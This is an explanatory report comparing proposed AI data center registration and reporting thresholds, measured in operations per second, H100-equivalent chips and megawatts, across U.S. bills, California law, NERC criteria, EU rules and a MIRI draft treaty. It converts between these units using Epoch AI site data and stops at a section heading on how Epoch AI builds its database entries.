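# How Many Existing Data Centers Proposed AI Registration Thresholds Would Cover

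## The proposed thresholds and what each one counts

A registry of AI computing sites is a public authority's list of the data centers where companies run artificial intelligence on a large scale. Data centers are buildings full of servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. An entry would normally give a site's location, its size and the company responsible for it. The U.S. government is only starting to collect this information. In 2026 its energy statistics office, the Energy Information Administration, launched three voluntary pilot surveys, for which it had identified 196 companies operating data centers in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, according to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand* (2026).

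A registration threshold is the size at or above which a site or its owner must register with, or report to, an authority. Lawmakers, grid authorities and researchers have proposed more than a dozen, some measured in operations per second, some in AI chips and most in megawatts of electricity. A threshold's registry size is the number of entries it would produce, counted as either sites or owners. No published count seems to cover all the proposed thresholds. Such a count has to start with how each threshold is worded, because two thresholds with the same number can cover different sites.

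### What a registry is for

One purpose of registration is to track who could train a dangerous AI system. The most demanding version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 1e24 total arithmetic operations (1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for those between 1e22 and 1e24. Inspectors cannot see a training run from outside, but they can find the chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive, specialised and made by a concentrated supply chain. The treaty's members would therefore locate existing chips, track new ones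 from the factory, and ban large concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities.

Grid authorities worry that a very large electricity user can disrupt the system around it. PJM, the grid operator for an area that includes 13 states, plans a registry of data centers and other large users whose power it may cut during a shortage (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). Several bills in Congress have a third aim, which is to inform the public how much water and power a data center uses.

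These purposes require different thresholds. Sixteen top-end chips matter to a treaty inspector but draw too little power for a grid operator to notice, while a 200-megawatt cryptocurrency mine matters to the grid operator and not to the inspector.

### Why the size of the registry matters

A low threshold requires filings from small operators who pose little of the risk in question. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 reporting rule would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called this a vast underestimate and added that quarterly reports would also burden the agency, which would have to read them quickly. CCIA represents the companies that would file, and it offered no figure of its own. At the government's figure of 333 hours each, 1,500 companies would spend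 about 500,000 hours a year, though this is an illustration and not a forecast.

The problem for the agency came up again when the Energy Department proposed federal connection rules for electricity users above 20 megawatts. PJM (2025) asked whether a 20-megawatt threshold would capture too many loads and clog the connection process, since data centers tend to be much larger. This concern applies only partly to a registry, because a new grid connection takes engineering work, while a registry entry may be little more than a form. But some registries impose heavy duties. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* warns data center companies that registration with NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, brings new compliance burdens and substantial enforcement risk.

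A high threshold has the opposite problem. Large sites near the top of the market are hard to miss anyway, and someone who wants to avoid registration can deliberately stay below the threshold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an evader who buys thousands of chips, spreads them over small installations that each fall under the limit, and links them over the internet for one training job. If inspectors happen to find one installation, its owner can deny doing anything wrong.

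### The terms

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplication, on many numbers at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparison. FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations per second. For a site, it means the theoretical peak of all its AI chips together, which is higher than real workloads reach. The figure also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI chips and data centers, therefore uses a fixed unit called the H100-equivalent (H100e). A site's H100e is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by 1.979e15, the peak of one H100. That peak excludes any speedup from sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation.

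FLOP/s, the number of operations a cluster can perform per second, is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations in a training run. A cluster running at a peak of 1e20 FLOP/s would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 1e26 operations (1e26 ÷ 1e20, derived), and longer in practice.

Epoch AI defines a site as one or more nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or facility operator. A cluster is a set of AI chips with connections fast enough for them to work on one job. A site may hold several clusters, so its total can exceed a threshold even if no single cluster does.

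IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers and network equipment, measured in megawatts (MW, millions of watts). Facility power is IT power plus the power used for cooling and other overhead.

One site can involve three companies. Here, the owner is the company that owns the chips, the operator runs the building, and the tenant rents the computing. For example, an AI developer may rent chips from a cloud company that keeps them in a building run by a property firm. Depending on the law, that arrangement could require one registry entry or three.

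### Operations per second

The best-known compute threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. These reports, which amounted to a registry, had to cover details including each cluster's existence and location. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and had a theoretical maximum of 1e20 operations per second for training AI. That maximum is equivalent to about 50,500 H100e, the unit Epoch AI uses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

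By then, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had proposed its own version, which would add the reporting duty to its existing surveys of American industry (BIS 2024). According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule would cover clusters capable of at least 1e20 operations per second with networking of 300 Gbit/s or faster. This kept the order's compute threshold but tripled its network threshold. A cluster with enough computing capacity and 200 Gbit/s links would therefore have met the order's test but not the proposed rule's.

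A company above the threshold would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of its plans for the next six months, then answer any questions within 30 days and follow-up questions within seven. Commerce asked the public whether the thresholds needed updating. In response, CCIA asked for consistent guidance on how to measure compute, which is relevant to any compute threshold. The rule was still a proposal when the order behind it was revoked.

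### Chips

The MIRI draft sets its threshold at more than 16 H100-equivalents. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university department or a small company could cross the threshold with one purchase. The threshold is meant to be lenient enough that private individuals would never break the rule by accident.

MIRI's proposal requires registration of any "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work together over any network. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas the executive order required both a shared building and a fast network. MIRI picked 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links inside AI hardware and faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center.

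The definition also gives the threshold as 15,840 TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second), or 990 per chip. That is the H100's 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's unit uses the 8-bit speed. The threshold is 16 H100s by either measure, but the two measures may give different counts for chips with a different ratio between the two speeds.

In April 2026 MIRI suggested adding a second test to deal with the scattered installations described above. It would cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. An installation would have to register if it exceeded either limit. Eight chips with twice the memory of an H100 would reach the new limit, regardless of their speed. MIRI says the change would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many installations, each of which could be discovered. These figures come from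 a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales no one has yet tried, and MIRI had not published the full study when it announced them. No government has adopted any of this, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will is missing.

### Megawatts: duties to register

California has the first of the power thresholds with legal force. Governor Newsom signed AB 1577 on September 21, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Mondaq (2026), the law applies to data centers with an electrical capacity of 10 MW or more, regardless of what they compute. Once a site has power, its owner or operator must give the California Energy Commission the site's name and address, a contact, the date it began operating, its floor area and its expected peak capacity. All covered sites, including existing ones, must also file annual reports. These list maximum load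 and installed IT capacity separately, which makes them well suited to comparing thresholds.

The law is unusual in requiring filings only from a facility's "owner or operator," which it defines as whoever oversees daily operations for the entire facility, regardless of who rents space or keeps equipment there. A cloud company with ten thousand chips in a building someone else runs does not have to file. The law exempts publicly owned facilities, some utility facilities, and publicly funded research, public safety and national security sites. The commission will publish only anonymous, aggregate data, and the law sets no deadline for setting up the process.

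The federal counterpart comes from NERC, which in April 2026 posted draft criteria for a new kind of registered company, the "computational load entity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) lists four conditions: the company uses power for computing or hosts others who do; it contributes to a combined connected load of at least 20 MW; it connects to the bulk grid at a single point, at 60 kilovolts or more; and it hosts at least 1 MW of computing. NERC (2026) gave the same three numbers in its Level 3 Alert, a notice that asks grid companies to act on critical risks. The voltage condition excludes data centers of any size on ordinary local distribution lines. But if "contributes" is read literally, a company with 1 MW of servers might have to register because its neighbors behind the same connection bring the total to 20 MW.

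On July 16, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered it to produce registry criteria and reliability standards for these loads by December 31, 2026 (FERC, 2026). Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) notes that NERC had already set that date as a voluntary target. By August, NERC (2026) had revised its proposal and split the single category into Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. A site where these are different companies would produce two entries. The 20 MW figure comes from the April draft and may not be final.

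PJM's registry would also be mandatory, according to National Law Review (2026). Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that PJM asked FERC on August 13 to approve the registry and a new service that would let large users connect before there is enough generation to cover them. New large loads that do not bring enough generation of their own would reduce their use before other customers do (PJM, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* gives 50 MW as the PJM board's proposed definition of a large load addition in demand forecasts, so that figure should not be taken as the registry's threshold.

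### Megawatts: duties to report

If every site above the threshold must file and the authority publishes the results, a reporting law produces something close to a register, even though that is not its purpose.

The lowest power thresholds of this kind are European. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires annual reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is a twentieth of California's figure and a narrower measure. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, also from 2023, sets its threshold at 300 kilowatts of connected power and collects the reports in a national register. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would cover data centers with at least 1 MW of IT load, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the center only for its own use.

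Thresholds proposed in Congress range from 20 to 50 MW. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), posted on Senator Josh Hawley's website, covers data centers with a power demand of 20 MW or more. It imposes duties on any private company that owns, operates or maintains one, or plans to within five years. Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to bills, describes a national public reporting system that would collect utility use for the past and next five years, land purchases and agreements with utilities.

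U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054) sets its threshold at 25 MW of power demand. The operator of each covered site would report its water and electricity use, backup power and other details every year, and sites already running would have 180 days to make a first disclosure. Penalties would be up to $50,000 a day for negligent failures and $100,000 a day for deliberate ones, so operators of sites near the threshold would have good reason to measure demand carefully. Centers that the federal government owns and runs for its own use would be exempt. For a tax provision only, the bill also defines an "AI data center" as one with at least one graphics processor and at least 20 percent of the facility in use for AI, with no megawatt figure. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the disclosure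 duty applies whether or not a site does any AI work, that the bill gives no method for calculating the 20 percent, and that no federal agency has clear authority to collect the fines.

H.R. 9183 is the only proposal that explicitly limits its reporting duty to AI. Representative Don Beyer introduced it in June 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes its terms. The bill would cover any facility or connected group with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW that houses equipment for AI training, inference (running a finished model) or deployment. Operators would have to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency each year. Senator Ed Markey has a companion bill, S. 4727.

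U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction and upgrades until Congress passes a list of protections. It is included here because it would also require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center. A site qualifies if it has more than 20 MW of rated capacity or peak load and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. This test is clever because an inspector can check for dense racks and coolant pipes without knowing what the servers compute. The bill weakens the threshold by also covering sites used for AI development or operation "at scale", a term it does not quantify.

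None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. King & Spalding thought Senator Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended, though the issues may return in 2027.

### Megawatts: rules about grid costs

The remaining thresholds determine who pays for power lines. They don't create a list of sites and are relevant here only as examples of numbers that legislators found acceptable.

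The most important threshold is in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, as FOX 5 DC's *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* reports. The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a law firm commentary, describes the text that senators released on September 30. In that text, Section 2107(b) keeps utilities from passing a data center's extra costs on to other customers, and it applies to a "covered load" of 20 MW or more. The load can be at one site or several under common ownership, and a project built in phases counts if it is expected to reach 20 MW when complete. Section 2107(a), which covers transmission pricing, has no size threshold.

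The 20 MW threshold probably survived into law. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) still gave that figure for the version the Senate passed. But other wording changed before the act was signed. The September text gave FERC 270 days to revise its pricing policy, and the signed act gives it 90, according to Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique*. According to the same article, the retail provisions apply only to sites that connect from now on, so applying the 20 MW threshold to existing sites is hypothetical in any case.

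Section 2114 of the bill would be the most useful part for a registry count because it requires new reporting on data center load. The Legal 500 describes the section's "data center entity" as an end user, or a group of end users in one place, whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment. The description mentions no minimum size. If the enacted section also has none, the reporting requirement covers every dedicated data center in the country, and the neighboring section's 20 MW threshold would not apply.

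H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act, has the highest threshold, at 100 MW. It would direct state regulators to consider making data centers above that size pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it 417 to 3 in September, and Senate Democrats then blocked it, Broadband Breakfast reports. An earlier draft could have applied to any project with peak demand of 100 MW or more, before a House committee narrowed it to data centers, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*.

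The Energy Department's proposal for connecting loads over 20 MW, which PJM criticised, drew nearly 200 comments, according to ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules*. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend or explain their existing rules for large loads, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026).

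### The thresholds side by side

The table gives registration duties first, then reporting duties, then the grid-cost and connection rules.

| Proposal | Threshold | What it measures | Duty | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 1e20 operations per second | Peak of a cluster in one data center, links above 100 Gbit/s | Report existence, location and computing power | No force since January 2025 | Text of the order |
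| Commerce's proposed rule | 1e20 operations per second | Peak of a cluster, links of 300 Gbit/s or faster | Quarterly notice | Proposal from 2024, never in force | Akin Gump |
| MIRI draft treaty | More than 16 H100e | Chips in one place or working together | Registration and monitoring | Proposal by a nonprofit | Scher and colleagues |
| MIRI's 2026 revision | More than 16 H100e or 1,280 GB of memory | Same | Same | Same | MIRI |
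| California AB 1577 | 10 MW | Electrical capacity of a data center | File identity and size with the state, then annual reports | Law, in effect from January 1, 2027 | Mondaq |
| NERC draft criteria | 20 MW, at 60 kV or more, with 1 MW of computing | Combined load at one grid connection | Registration with NERC | April draft, later revised; final criteria due December 31, 2026 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
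| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 0.5 MW | Installed IT power | Annual report | In force | Text of the directive |
| GRID Act | 20 MW | Power demand of a data center | Public reporting | Senate bill | U.S. Senate |
| S. 4214 | Over 20 MW plus dense racks or liquid cooling; or AI "at scale" | Rated capacity or peak load of a site under common control | Construction ban, government reports on each site | Senate bill | U.S. Senate |
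| S. 5054 | 25 MW | Power demand of a data center | Annual disclosure | Senate bill | U.S. Senate |
| H.R. 9183 | Over 50 MW, AI sites only | Peak load or rated capacity | Annual environmental report | House bill | Broadband Breakfast |
| Affordability and Jobs Act, section 2107(b) | 20 MW (September text) | Demand of one or more sites under common ownership | Pay own grid costs | Law since December 3, 2026 | The Legal 500 |
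| Energy Department proposal | Over 20 MW | Load on the transmission grid | Federal connection rules | FERC inquiry into six grid operators | ENR |
| H.R. 9340 | Over 100 MW | Data center load | States consider cost rules | Passed the House, stuck in the Senate | Broadband Breakfast |

### Where equal numbers part ways

Five of the power thresholds are set at 20 MW, but they would not cover the same data centers. NERC's draft uses connected load capability, so it would probably include a site that has capacity for 30 MW but has never drawn more than 15 MW. So would S. 4214, if the site has liquid cooling, because rated capacity alone is enough. The GRID Act refers to "power demand" and seems to exclude the site until it draws more power. The EU directive measures IT power. The only American threshold that does so is the secondary 1 MW condition in NERC's draft, so a count based on IT power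 has to add overhead before it can be compared with the American thresholds of 20 MW or more.

S. 5054 and the GRID Act both take their definition of "data center" from a 2007 energy law. As Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* explains, the term means a facility that primarily contains electronic equipment for handling digital information. This definition excludes a factory with a large server hall but includes an ordinary web-hosting center and, presumably, a bank's records center. At the general power thresholds, the registry would therefore include more than AI sites, so a dataset of AI sites can supply only part of the count.

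Some proposals also cover planned sites. Commerce proposed requiring reports on clusters up to six months before they existed, the GRID Act uses a five-year horizon, and the September version of the Affordability and Jobs Act counts a phased project at its final size. Because so much construction is under way, a registry under any of these rules would be longer from its first day than a count of existing sites suggests.

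## Converting between operations per second, chips and megawatts

Each chip model has a rated speed and a known power draw, so anyone who knows which chips a site holds, and how many, can work out both its operations per second and its megawatts. If the chip model is unknown, anyone converting between the units has to assume one, and different assumptions give a range of results. That range can be wide enough that whether a site has to register depends on the chip assumed.

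### The formulas

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formulas behind the organisation's site estimates. Four of them are enough to compare thresholds:

- performance (FLOP/s) = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip
- H100e = performance ÷ 1.979e15
- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14
- facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking in its server. The factor of 1.14 adds the rest of the site's IT equipment. Epoch AI based this factor on expert advice and the reference design of an Nvidia rack. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. The default is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence about a particular site.

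The first phase of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, illustrates these conversions. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a company filing described it as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Each processor peaks at about 5e15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the first phase's performance was 110,000 × 5e15 = 5.5e20 FLOP/s, or 278,000 H100e. Its IT power was 210 × 1.14 = 239 MW, and at the default peak PUE of 1.4 its facility power would be about 335 MW (derived). A company asked only for "megawatts" could therefore report 210, 239 or 335 MW in good faith.

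Chip counts can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two AI chips, and one rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 chips. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean single chips when they give a number of GB200s, but a law that counted chips would have to define whether the unit is a single chip or a superchip.

When only the power is known, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power of one chip and by overhead factors for the server and for other IT equipment. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, it uses a combined factor of 1.74. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the same factor would give about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, or roughly 820 H100s per megawatt of IT power (derived). This is only a rough check because the H100 is an Nvidia chip, and Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from their data sheets.

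### Precision and sparsity

The number of H100s needed to reach 1e20 operations per second, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, depends on two details that are easy to leave out of a rule.

A chip's operations per second depend on precision, which is how many bits represent each number, and on sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. Sparsity helps only if enough of a neural network's numbers are zero and the zeros fall in a regular pattern. Nvidia says sparsity doubles the speed of the H100's main arithmetic units when those conditions are met. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

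Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 TFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and 1,979 for 16-bit numbers, both marked with an asterisk that means "with sparsity". Without sparsity the speeds are half as high, as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* explains. The figure 1,979 is easy to misread because it is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it.

The chip counts in the table are 1e20 divided by each figure for the H100 and for the Rubin, Nvidia's current top chip, then rounded. "Dense" means without sparsity.

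| Number format | H100, TFLOP/s | H100s for 1e20 | Rubin, TFLOP/s | Rubins for 1e20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 990 | 101,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1,979 | 50,500 | Not listed | – |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 50,500 | 17,500 | 5,700 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 25,300 | Not listed | – |
| 4-bit, dense | Not listed | – | 35,000 | 2,900 |
| 4-bit, sparse | Not listed | – | 50,000 | 2,000 |

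A rule that names neither precision nor sparsity could therefore start at 25,300 H100s or at 101,000, a fourfold range, because each omission adds a factor of two. The executive order refers to a theoretical maximum, which suggests the highest number on the data sheet, but it also specifies training, which suggests 8-bit numbers without sparsity. The second reading seems more sensible and gives a threshold of 50,500 H100s.

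With Rubins the range is wider. Nvidia rates the chip at 4,000 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 50,000 for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, so the threshold falls between 2,000 and 25,000 chips, a factor of 12.5. The 4-bit figures could also matter for training, not just for running finished models, because Nvidia lists the dense 4-bit figure, 35,000 TFLOP/s, as a training speed. If developers start training with 4-bit numbers, 2,900 Rubins would arguably meet the order's definition.

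Numerical precision matters for small clusters too. Four Rubins reach 16,000 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, just over the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the treaty used 8-bit speeds, two would be enough (derived). MIRI's proposed memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would make no difference to a Rubin owner, because it takes five chips, at 288 gigabytes each, to exceed it, and four already exceed the speed limit. It would matter for the B300, the model before the Rubin, because five B300s exceed the memory limit but it takes seven to reach the 16-bit speed limit.

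Companies that copy figures from data sheets will not all file on the same basis, because Nvidia's H100 sheet gives 8-bit speed with sparsity and its Rubin sheet gives it without. For a rack of 72 B300s, one Nvidia page gives an 8-bit speed of 720,000 TFLOP/s "without sparsity", or 10,000 per chip. Reference notes by Glenn Lockwood give 5,000 per chip without sparsity and 10,000 with it. Epoch AI's count for Colossus 2 also implies about 5,000, so the label on Nvidia's page is probably wrong. A company that relied on that label would think it had reached 1e20 FLOP/s with 10,000 B300s when it needed 20,000.

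Even "8-bit" can be ambiguous, because chips handle integers (whole numbers) and floating-point numbers (numbers with a movable decimal point) separately, sometimes at different speeds. The H100 is equally fast at both, but according to Lockwood, the B300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit floating-point numbers and only 165 trillion with 8-bit integers. A precise rule would specify 8-bit floating-point operations without sparsity.

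The H100e has some of the same problems. In its separate dataset of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips), Epoch AI divides each cluster's highest dense speed for 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers by the H100's 8-bit speed. Frontier, a U.S. government supercomputer in Tennessee, is rated at 7,283 H100e. Its AMD chips are no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so comparing 16-bit speeds would give about 14,600 (derived). Epoch AI warns that H100 equivalents are not "a well defined measurement", though they work fairly well for machines built since about 2021.

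H100 equivalents (H100e) are still much better than a plain count of chips. The first seven buildings at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, hold nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts them at 300,000 H100e, or about 0.6 H100e per chip. Reaching 1e20 operations per second would take about 84,000 Trainium2 chips, compared with 5,700 Rubin chips (derived).

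### The megawatts behind 1e20

The table shows how much computing a megawatt supports at real sites. It uses Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites it lists, from a copy dated November 30, 2026, and adds two smaller sites for contrast, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (June 2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (July 2026). The last two columns are calculated from these figures. The first is H100e divided by IT power, and the second is 50,531 H100e (equal to 1e20 operations per second) divided by that result.

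| Site | H100e | IT power, MW | H100e per MW | IT power for 1e20, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,184 | 43 |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 | 789 | 64 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,237 | 41 |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 | 1,139 | 44 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 | 1,209 | 42 |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 | 812 | 62 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 | 169 | 189 | 267 |

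A cluster at the executive order's threshold would need about 41 MW of IT power with the chips in Abilene, Texas, 43 MW with those in Colossus 2, and 64 MW with those in New Carlisle. Cooling and other overhead raise the range to between 49 and 90 MW of facility power, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2 at the low end and 1.4 at the high end. By this measure, a single building at Abilene is well over the threshold. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first building holds about 50,000 GB200 chips, or 127,000 H100e, with 103 MW of power.

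Zhangbei, in northern China, is the exception. Epoch AI estimates that it uses H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to meet American export limits. With those chips, 1e20 operations per second would take 267 MW. Zhangbei has 169 MW, which is far above every power threshold proposed in the United States but supports only about two thirds of 1e20 operations per second. A worldwide count that used a single conversion rate based on American sites would therefore overstate the computing at some Chinese sites.

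For most sites, these ratios are less independent than they look because they mostly reflect Epoch AI's guess about the chips. Epoch AI estimates the IT power, infers the likely chips from what the owner was buying at the time, and calculates the H100e from those. The ratios for Abilene and Colossus 2 are more reliable because companies disclosed both chip numbers and power. Colossus 2's ratio has also held steady as the site grew. In August it had 1,112,000 H100e on 946 MW, or 1,175 per megawatt, within one percent of the November figure.

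According to Epoch AI, the IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so a site listed at 50 MW probably has between 36 and 70 MW. That range is about as wide as the differences between chips among the five largest sites.

All these figures are capacities, but some of the bills refer to power demand. Epoch AI says data centers of this kind typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If regulators read "20 MW of demand" as an average, the threshold would correspond to 25 to 33 MW of facility capacity (derived from 20 ÷ 0.8 and 20 ÷ 0.6). If they read it as the highest demand of the year, the corresponding capacity would be much closer to 20 MW.

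### Why newer chips move the lines

Chips' speed has grown faster than their power use. With each new chip generation, a threshold in operations per second therefore corresponds to fewer megawatts, and a threshold in megawatts allows more computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months because they used more chips and better ones.

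The first seven buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle site use Trainium2 chips and provide about 754 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Amazon is adding 14 more buildings, which Epoch AI expects to open in 2028 with Trainium3 chips. They would add 928,000 H100e on 888 MW, or 1,045 per megawatt. Reaching 1e20 operations per second would require 67 MW of IT power in the old buildings and 48 MW in the new ones (derived).

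The Rubin brings a bigger jump in operations per megawatt. Nvidia's specifications for a 100 MW site list 40,000 Rubins with a combined 7e20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is about 354,000 H100e, or 3,540 per megawatt, three times the ratio at Colossus 2. At that rate, a site needs only 14 MW to reach 1e20 operations per second (derived). This is a vendor's figure for an ideal site, and Nvidia does not specify whether the 100 MW is IT power or facility power, so real sites may get fewer operations per megawatt.

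Even so, Rubins would reverse the order of the thresholds. With the chips in today's largest sites, any cluster at 1e20 operations per second uses more than 20 MW, so the 20 MW proposals cover smaller clusters than the executive order did. A 20 MW site full of Rubins would have about 1.4e20 operations per second, so a cluster could pass 1e20 and stay under 20 MW. It would still have to register in California, where the threshold is 10 MW.

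Part of the gain in speed per megawatt comes from the choice of precision. Reaching 1e20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers takes about 62 MW of H100s, assuming roughly 1.2 kilowatts per chip, but only 14 MW of Rubins, less than a quarter as much. On 16-bit numbers, it takes about 123 MW of H100s or 63 MW of Rubins, a saving of only about half (derived). The megawatt equivalent of a threshold would therefore go out of date more slowly if the threshold were defined by 16-bit speed rather than 8-bit speed.

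Nvidia is working with Noetra on a planned Japanese national AI site with 27,500 Rubin chips. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, the average in Nvidia's 100 MW design, the site would need about 69 MW. Its peak would be 4.8e20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, nearly five times the executive order's threshold, but only 1.1e20 on 16-bit numbers (derived).

### The thresholds on one scale

The table below converts each threshold using the ratios at the five largest sites, 789 to 1,237 H100e per megawatt of IT power. It treats the American and German megawatt thresholds as facility power and the EU and British ones as IT power. Assuming a site draws 1.2 to 1.4 megawatts in total for each megawatt of IT power, one megawatt of facility power supports between 563 H100e (789 ÷ 1.4) and 1,031 H100e (1,237 ÷ 1.2). All conversions use Epoch AI's figures of November 30, 2026, and 8-bit speed without sparsity.

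The computing figures for the power thresholds apply only to a site full of AI chips. A site full of Rubin chips could have about three times as much computing power as the highest figure shown.

H.R. 9183's 50 MW is the power threshold closest to the executive order's 1e20 operations per second. The 20 MW proposals start at less than half as much computing. A rack of 72 GB200 chips uses about 157 kilowatts of IT power, according to the Colossus 2 filing, so four racks would exceed the EU's 500-kilowatt threshold and two would exceed Germany's 300-kilowatt threshold. One rack is equivalent to about 182 H100s, 11 times MIRI's limit (derived).

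| Threshold | FLOP/s | H100e | IT power, MW | Facility power, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty: more than 16 H100e | 3.2e16 | 16 | 0.013–0.020 | 0.016–0.028 |
| Germany: 0.3 MW connected power | 3.3e17–6.1e17 | 170–310 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.3 |
| EU directive: 0.5 MW IT power | 7.8e17–1.2e18 | 390–620 | 0.5 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Britain, general: 1 MW IT load | 1.6e18–2.4e18 | 790–1,240 | 1 | 1.2–1.4 |
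| Britain, own use only: 10 MW IT load | 1.6e19–2.4e19 | 7,900–12,400 | 10 | 12–14 |
| California AB 1577: 10 MW | 1.1e19–2.0e19 | 5,600–10,300 | 7.1–8.3 | 10 |
| NERC draft, GRID Act, S. 4214, Affordability and Jobs Act, Energy Department: 20 MW | 2.2e19–4.1e19 | 11,300–20,600 | 14–17 | 20 |
| S. 5054: 25 MW | 2.8e19–5.1e19 | 14,100–25,800 | 18–21 | 25 |
| H.R. 9183: over 50 MW | 5.6e19–1.0e20 | 28,200–51,500 | 36–42 | 50 |
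| Executive Order 14110 and Commerce's proposed rule: 1e20 FLOP/s | 1e20 | 50,500 | 41–64 | 49–90 |
| H.R. 9340: over 100 MW | 1.1e20–2.0e20 | 56,300–103,000 | 71–83 | 100 |

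## What the public datasets record and miss

Counting the sites above a threshold requires a list of sites and their sizes. Most companies don't publish this information, and the registries that would require it don't exist yet. The best public substitute is the AI Data Centers database from Epoch AI, which reported 99 entries as of November 30, 2026. Epoch AI's researchers estimated most of the database's computing figures from satellite images, permits and chip sales, so every count made from it depends on how they built it.

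### How Epoch AI builds an entry

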